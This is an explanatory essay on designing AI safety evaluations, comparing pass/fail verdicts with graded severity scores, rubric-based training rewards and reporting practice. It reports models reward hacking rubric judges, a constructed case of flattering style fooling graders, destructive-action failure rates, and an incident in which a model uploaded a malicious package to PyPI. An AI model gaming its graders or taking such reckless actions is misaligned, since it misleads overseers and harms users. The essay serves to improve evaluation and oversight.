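If the evaluator derives each verdict from the same noisy grade, random grading errors that follow a bell curve don't change the percentages in the table, because the noisy scores still follow a bell curve, only a wider one. The comparison changes if graders can judge pass or fail more accurately than severity. Let *r* be the ICC of a single grader, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between outputs. A noisy grade keeps a fraction *r* of the information in a perfect one, so an error-free verdict with the cut-off at the median is better whenever *r* is below 0.64. The students in Li and colleagues' experiment had an *r* of about 0.65 each, which would make the two options almost equal. With a cut-off that 1% of outputs exceed, *r* would have to be below 0.07 for the verdict to be better.

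But verdicts have errors too, and these do the most damage when violations are rare. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, the share of information kept by the 1% cut-off falls from 7.2% to 3.6%.

Real violation scores are also heavily skewed, because most outputs comply and score 0. Suppose 1% of outputs break the norm, and the severity of those violations has a standard deviation equal to its mean. If two systems differ only in how often they break the norm, the average score over all outputs gives about half as much information about the difference as the violation rate does, because variation in severity adds noise. But the violation rate gives no information about differences in severity. An evaluator with skewed scores should therefore compare the rate and severity of violations separately.

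### Stretches that verdicts hide

The formula for lost information assumed that the evaluator knows how widely the scores vary. Cole (2026) shows in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* that an evaluator who sees only the verdicts can miss a change in this spread. Cole treats each verdict as a comparison between a hidden score and a cut-off, where higher scores are better. If the cut-off is 5 and four answers score 3, 4, 6 and 8, multiplying each answer's distance from the cut-off by 1.5 changes their scores to 2, 3.5, 6.5 and 9.5. The failing answers become worse and the passing ones better, but no verdict changes. In a safety test, violations could therefore become more serious while the violation rate stayed the same.

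A third grade can expose the stretch. Suppose a failing answer counts as "partial" if it is within 1 point of the cut-off. Here are two models with normally distributed scores:

| Model's scores | Pass | Partial | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 1 point below the cut-off, standard deviation 1 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Average 2 points below the cut-off, standard deviation 2 | 16% | 15% | 69% |

The pass rate gives only the number of standard deviations between the average score and the cut-off. This is one equation with two unknowns, the average and the standard deviation. The share of partial answers gives a second equation. Cole proves that if the scores are normally distributed and both cut-offs stay fixed, the two equations rule out any stretching of the scores. When a judge applies several criteria, each one needs its own third grade for partial answers. Comparing verdicts on different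 criteria doesn't help, because stretching the scores doesn't change their correlations.

To see how detectable a stretch would be in practice, Cole trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems (MATH), science problems (SciBench) and HealthBench. A larger Qwen model graded each MATH and SciBench answer on seven criteria. Cole fitted normal distributions to these grades, then stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which made 14 cases. With pass/fail labels, the stretch never changed the distribution of verdicts. With three grades, it moved between 2.3% and 11.5% of the probability to different combinations of grades. A statistical test on 1,024 answers, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect the stretch at least 96.5% of the time.

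The zeros for pass/fail follow from the mathematics, so the informative result is that an ordinary number of answers can reveal the stretch. But the test used the exact values of both distributions, which a real monitor would have to estimate. The theorem also requires the judge's cut-offs to stay fixed, and they drifted during training on both MATH and SciBench by more than sampling noise could explain. A scale with more grades would have more cut-offs to keep stable.

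Cole's middle grade is a failing grade, which is what a safety evaluator needs. A third grade that only divided compliant outputs into "good" and "excellent" would also reveal the stretch if the scores were perfectly normal. Without that assumption, it would give no information about how bad the violations were.

### Changes that no scale can reveal

Cole also needs a model of real progress to distinguish it from gaming. He assumes that one shared factor, something like general ability, raises the scores on all criteria in fixed proportions. On MATH, this model predicted the share of answers at each grade with an error of 0.119, compared with 0.322 for assuming no change. On SciBench, the error was 0.076, compared with 0.314. On HealthBench, the model did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.142 compared with 0.106. Cole suggests that clinical tasks are so varied that an AI model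 improves on each criterion separately.

The theorem about stretches doesn't depend on this model of progress. But most safety evaluations are more like medical advice than mathematics, and with medical advice an evaluator can't treat an unusual pattern of grades as a sign of gaming.

Some changes would stay hidden even with perfectly precise scores. A model might learn a confident, flattering style that raises its score on every criterion by exactly as much as a real improvement would. Cole constructed such a case from the MATH data. The two versions of the model differed by a predicted 18.25 percentage points in accuracy, but their grades had the same distribution over all 2,187 possible combinations. Four searches through training outputs found no natural example, so ordinary training is not known to produce this. Only outside evidence, such as the correct answers to the problems, can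 rule out such a case.

A limited number of grades also hides any change within a grade. If the top grade covers everything from deleting one folder to deleting a hospital's records, an AI that used to delete a folder and now deletes the records still gets the same grade. Cole recommends keeping at least three grades and checking apparent gains against evidence that the judge did not produce.

### The case for a hard line

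For some norms, any violation is unacceptable. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of prescribing codeine to children and treating patients who have severely reduced kidney function with aminoglycosides, a class of antibiotics. Someone who grades answers against these norms still has to decide which grades are acceptable, and only full compliance is.

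Verdicts also make it easier to hold a developer to account. If a contract or regulation forbids an act, one confirmed case is a breach, but a developer whose model averages 2.3 on a severity scale can dispute whether that is too high. Verdicts are also simpler to check, since a reviewer who confirms that an agent used a forbidden account doesn't have to decide how serious the violation was. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a training system that began with three grades and switched to two. Model judges agreed less with one another and with human experts on "partially satisfied" than on the other grades.

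An average can also hide a few extremely severe violations. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model an average score of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. That could mean that 40% of transcripts scored 2 and the rest scored 1, or that about 4% scored 10 and the rest scored 1.

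A violation rate doesn't solve this problem by itself. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, notes on another part of the same card, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of cases in a test of destructive actions, down from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. The fall is large, but the rate doesn't distinguish mild failures from catastrophic ones. Protection against catastrophic failures comes from a rule that one sufficiently bad violation fails the whole system.

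OpenAI uses a rule of this kind when it tests GPT-6 Astra against attackers who can try repeatedly to get harmful help. The model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving unsafe help on each independent attempt would succeed about 90% of the time against 100 attempts, but only about 37% against 1,000.

Checking whether a model ever crosses a hard line still takes many tests. If a model commits no violations in 1,000 independent tests, its true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar requests a day would commit 3,000 violations a day.

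### Scores as training rewards

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give whatever answers score highly, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured such exploitation on medical and science questions. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using a reward that combined yes-or-no verdicts into a grade, the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met.

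A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked how much of the improvement was real by reviewing the criteria that the trained model newly met according to its judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. These figures probably understate the problem, because they leave out criteria that only one or two panel members rejected.

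The judge's most common mistake, in about a third of the cases, was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Yes-or-no criteria therefore did not stop incomplete answers from getting full credit when the judge overlooked the missing part.

Medical training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still left problems. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but without the rubric the same panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics cause this, because 90.2% of their weight rewards answers for including something and only 8.6% goes to correctness and to things an answer must avoid. The trained model met slightly fewer of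 the criteria in that smaller group than before training. Most safety norms are prohibitions, so a reward with this balance would be a poor way to teach them.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), preventing easy criteria from compensating for critical ones mattered far more than the choice between pass/fail verdicts and grades, which made almost no difference. The paper trained models on medical rubrics and then tested them on physicians' criteria that were not part of the training. Before this training, the model scored 54.1. Training on the sum of separate criteria lowered the score to 26.0, because the model could make up for a missed emergency by adding easy advice. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 came after 2,165 characters. Grouping the criteria and giving credit only when a whole group was met raised the score to 36.8, and a version with four levels of credit for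 each group reached 36.3. Both scores were still well below the model's starting point.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) found a modest advantage for scoring with three outcomes instead of two. Models trained with yes-or-no scoring earned higher rewards but averaged 49.26 on medical tests, compared with 51.51 for models trained with three-way scoring. The third outcome was a penalty for incorrect content, so the result doesn't show that partial credit helps.

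Coarse scores can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. The training method in these studies compares several answers to the same prompt, so it needs their scores to differ. At one stage of training in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers got full marks on the rubric for 41.2% of prompts. If all eight answers break a norm, a pass/fail reward also gives them the same score, but a graded reward could still favour the mildest violation.

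Evaluators should therefore not use the training judge to decide whether a model is safe. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades answers with a stronger judge from a different model family and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases so that they could identify when a model began to exploit them.

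### Scales in use and mixed designs

Developers already use both formats, often in the same system card:

| Test | Scale | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, challenging prompts | Pass/fail | Share of safe responses |
| GPT-6 Astra, repeated attacks | Pass/fail over *n* attempts | Share of cases with no unsafe help |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding tasks | 0–4 | Number of flags at grade 3 or above |
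| Claude Mythos Preview, destructive actions | Pass/fail | Failure rate |
| Claude Mythos Preview, behavioural audit | 1–10 | Average score |

The grades are not comparable across developers, since a 3 is a serious violation on OpenAI's scale but fairly mild on Anthropic's. Even within one scale, a change in the average can be hard to interpret. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's audit, but an average alone would not show whether minor faults had become more common or serious ones had become worse.

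Wang and colleagues chose the format separately for each norm in their medical benchmark. Of its 17 safety criteria, eight cover absolute prohibitions and are pass/fail. The other nine require clinical judgment, such as adjusting a dose for a patient with kidney disease, and are graded on how completely the answer controls the risk. The 13 effectiveness criteria are divided in the same way, five pass/fail and eight graded. Specialists also weighted each of the 2,069 questions from 1 to 5 for clinical risk. The six models averaged 54.7% on safety, and their overall performance was 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios.

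The benchmark then combines all its scores into a weighted average, which loses much of the benefit of having absolute prohibitions. The best model, MedGPT, scored 0.912 for safety overall and 0.92 on absolutely contraindicated medicines, so its high total includes some violations of norms meant to have no exceptions. (MedGPT's developer, Medlinker, employs several of the benchmark's authors.) Reporting the absolute prohibitions separately would have kept those violations visible.

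*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses grades to compare the risk in a prompt with the risk in the model's response. People labelled 1,250 prompts and the responses from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity), which merges the eight levels of Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety scale. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3.2%.

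A pass/fail test would show only that 11.3% of the responses were harmful. The paired grades also show that 32 of the 40 escalations began with a harmless prompt, so a filter that checks only prompts would miss them. These 32 responses were fairly mild, with 29 at grade 1 and three at grade 2. All seven grade 3 responses were to harmful prompts. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover every grade, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

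Human labels were important because GPT-5 was not accurate enough to replace them. When Hu and colleagues gave it the public definitions of the Azure scale, it found only 48% of the harmful content in the responses, and 77% of its flags were wrong.

### A procedure for choosing

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for choosing between grades and verdicts, but the evidence supports these steps:

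1. Draw a hard line where a single violation would be reason enough to block a release, and where a checker can reliably tell whether it happened. "Give no dangerous advice" fails the second condition, but "never recommend codeine for a child" meets both.
2. Decide in advance how many tests each hard line needs, and keep the results out of any average.
3. Grade the other norms on at least three levels, with at least one cut-off that separates minor violations from serious ones.
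4. Grade violations of the hard lines too, after recording the verdict, so that developers know which to fix first.
5. If a graded norm also needs a verdict, fix the cut-off before anyone sees the results.

The developer should not set the cut-off alone, because it benefits from a lenient one. Bachmann and colleagues propose that stakeholders, including the public or its representatives, agree on binding cut-offs before development begins. They suggest procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme or strategic demands. Suppose five stakeholders would accept violation rates of at most 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 50%. The median is 1%, while the average is 10.7%. If the person who would accept 2% asked for 100% instead, the median would stay at 1% and the average would rise to about 30%. But the median does not reflect how strongly a vulnerable minority objects, so a norm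 that protects such a group may need a veto or an absolute limit.

People who agree on a threshold may still disagree about whether a system has met it. If the threshold is 1% and a model breaks the norm in 8 of 1,000 tests, the measured rate is 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 1.6%. The agreement should specify whether the measured rate or the top of this range must be below the threshold.

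The published results should include the violation rate, the number of outputs at each grade and the verdicts under other plausible cut-offs. The data from Hu and colleagues show how much the cut-off matters:

| Lowest grade that counts as a failure | Failures out of 1,250 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low severity) | 141 | 11.3% |
| 2 (medium severity) | 46 | 3.7% |
| 3 (high severity) | 7 | 0.6% |

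A developer who chose the cut-off after seeing these numbers could report a rate of either 11.3% or 0.6%. If the developer also published the number of outputs at each grade, readers could calculate all three rates.

The evaluator should also describe the worst violations individually and state how many outputs were searched, because the worst of 50,000 outputs is usually worse than the worst of 500. When Anthropic assessed several cybersecurity incidents, it singled out one in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository for Python software. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier system cards, but considered these incidents more serious than any similar behaviour reported there. The worst violation found in a test is therefore only a lower limit on how badly a system can behave.
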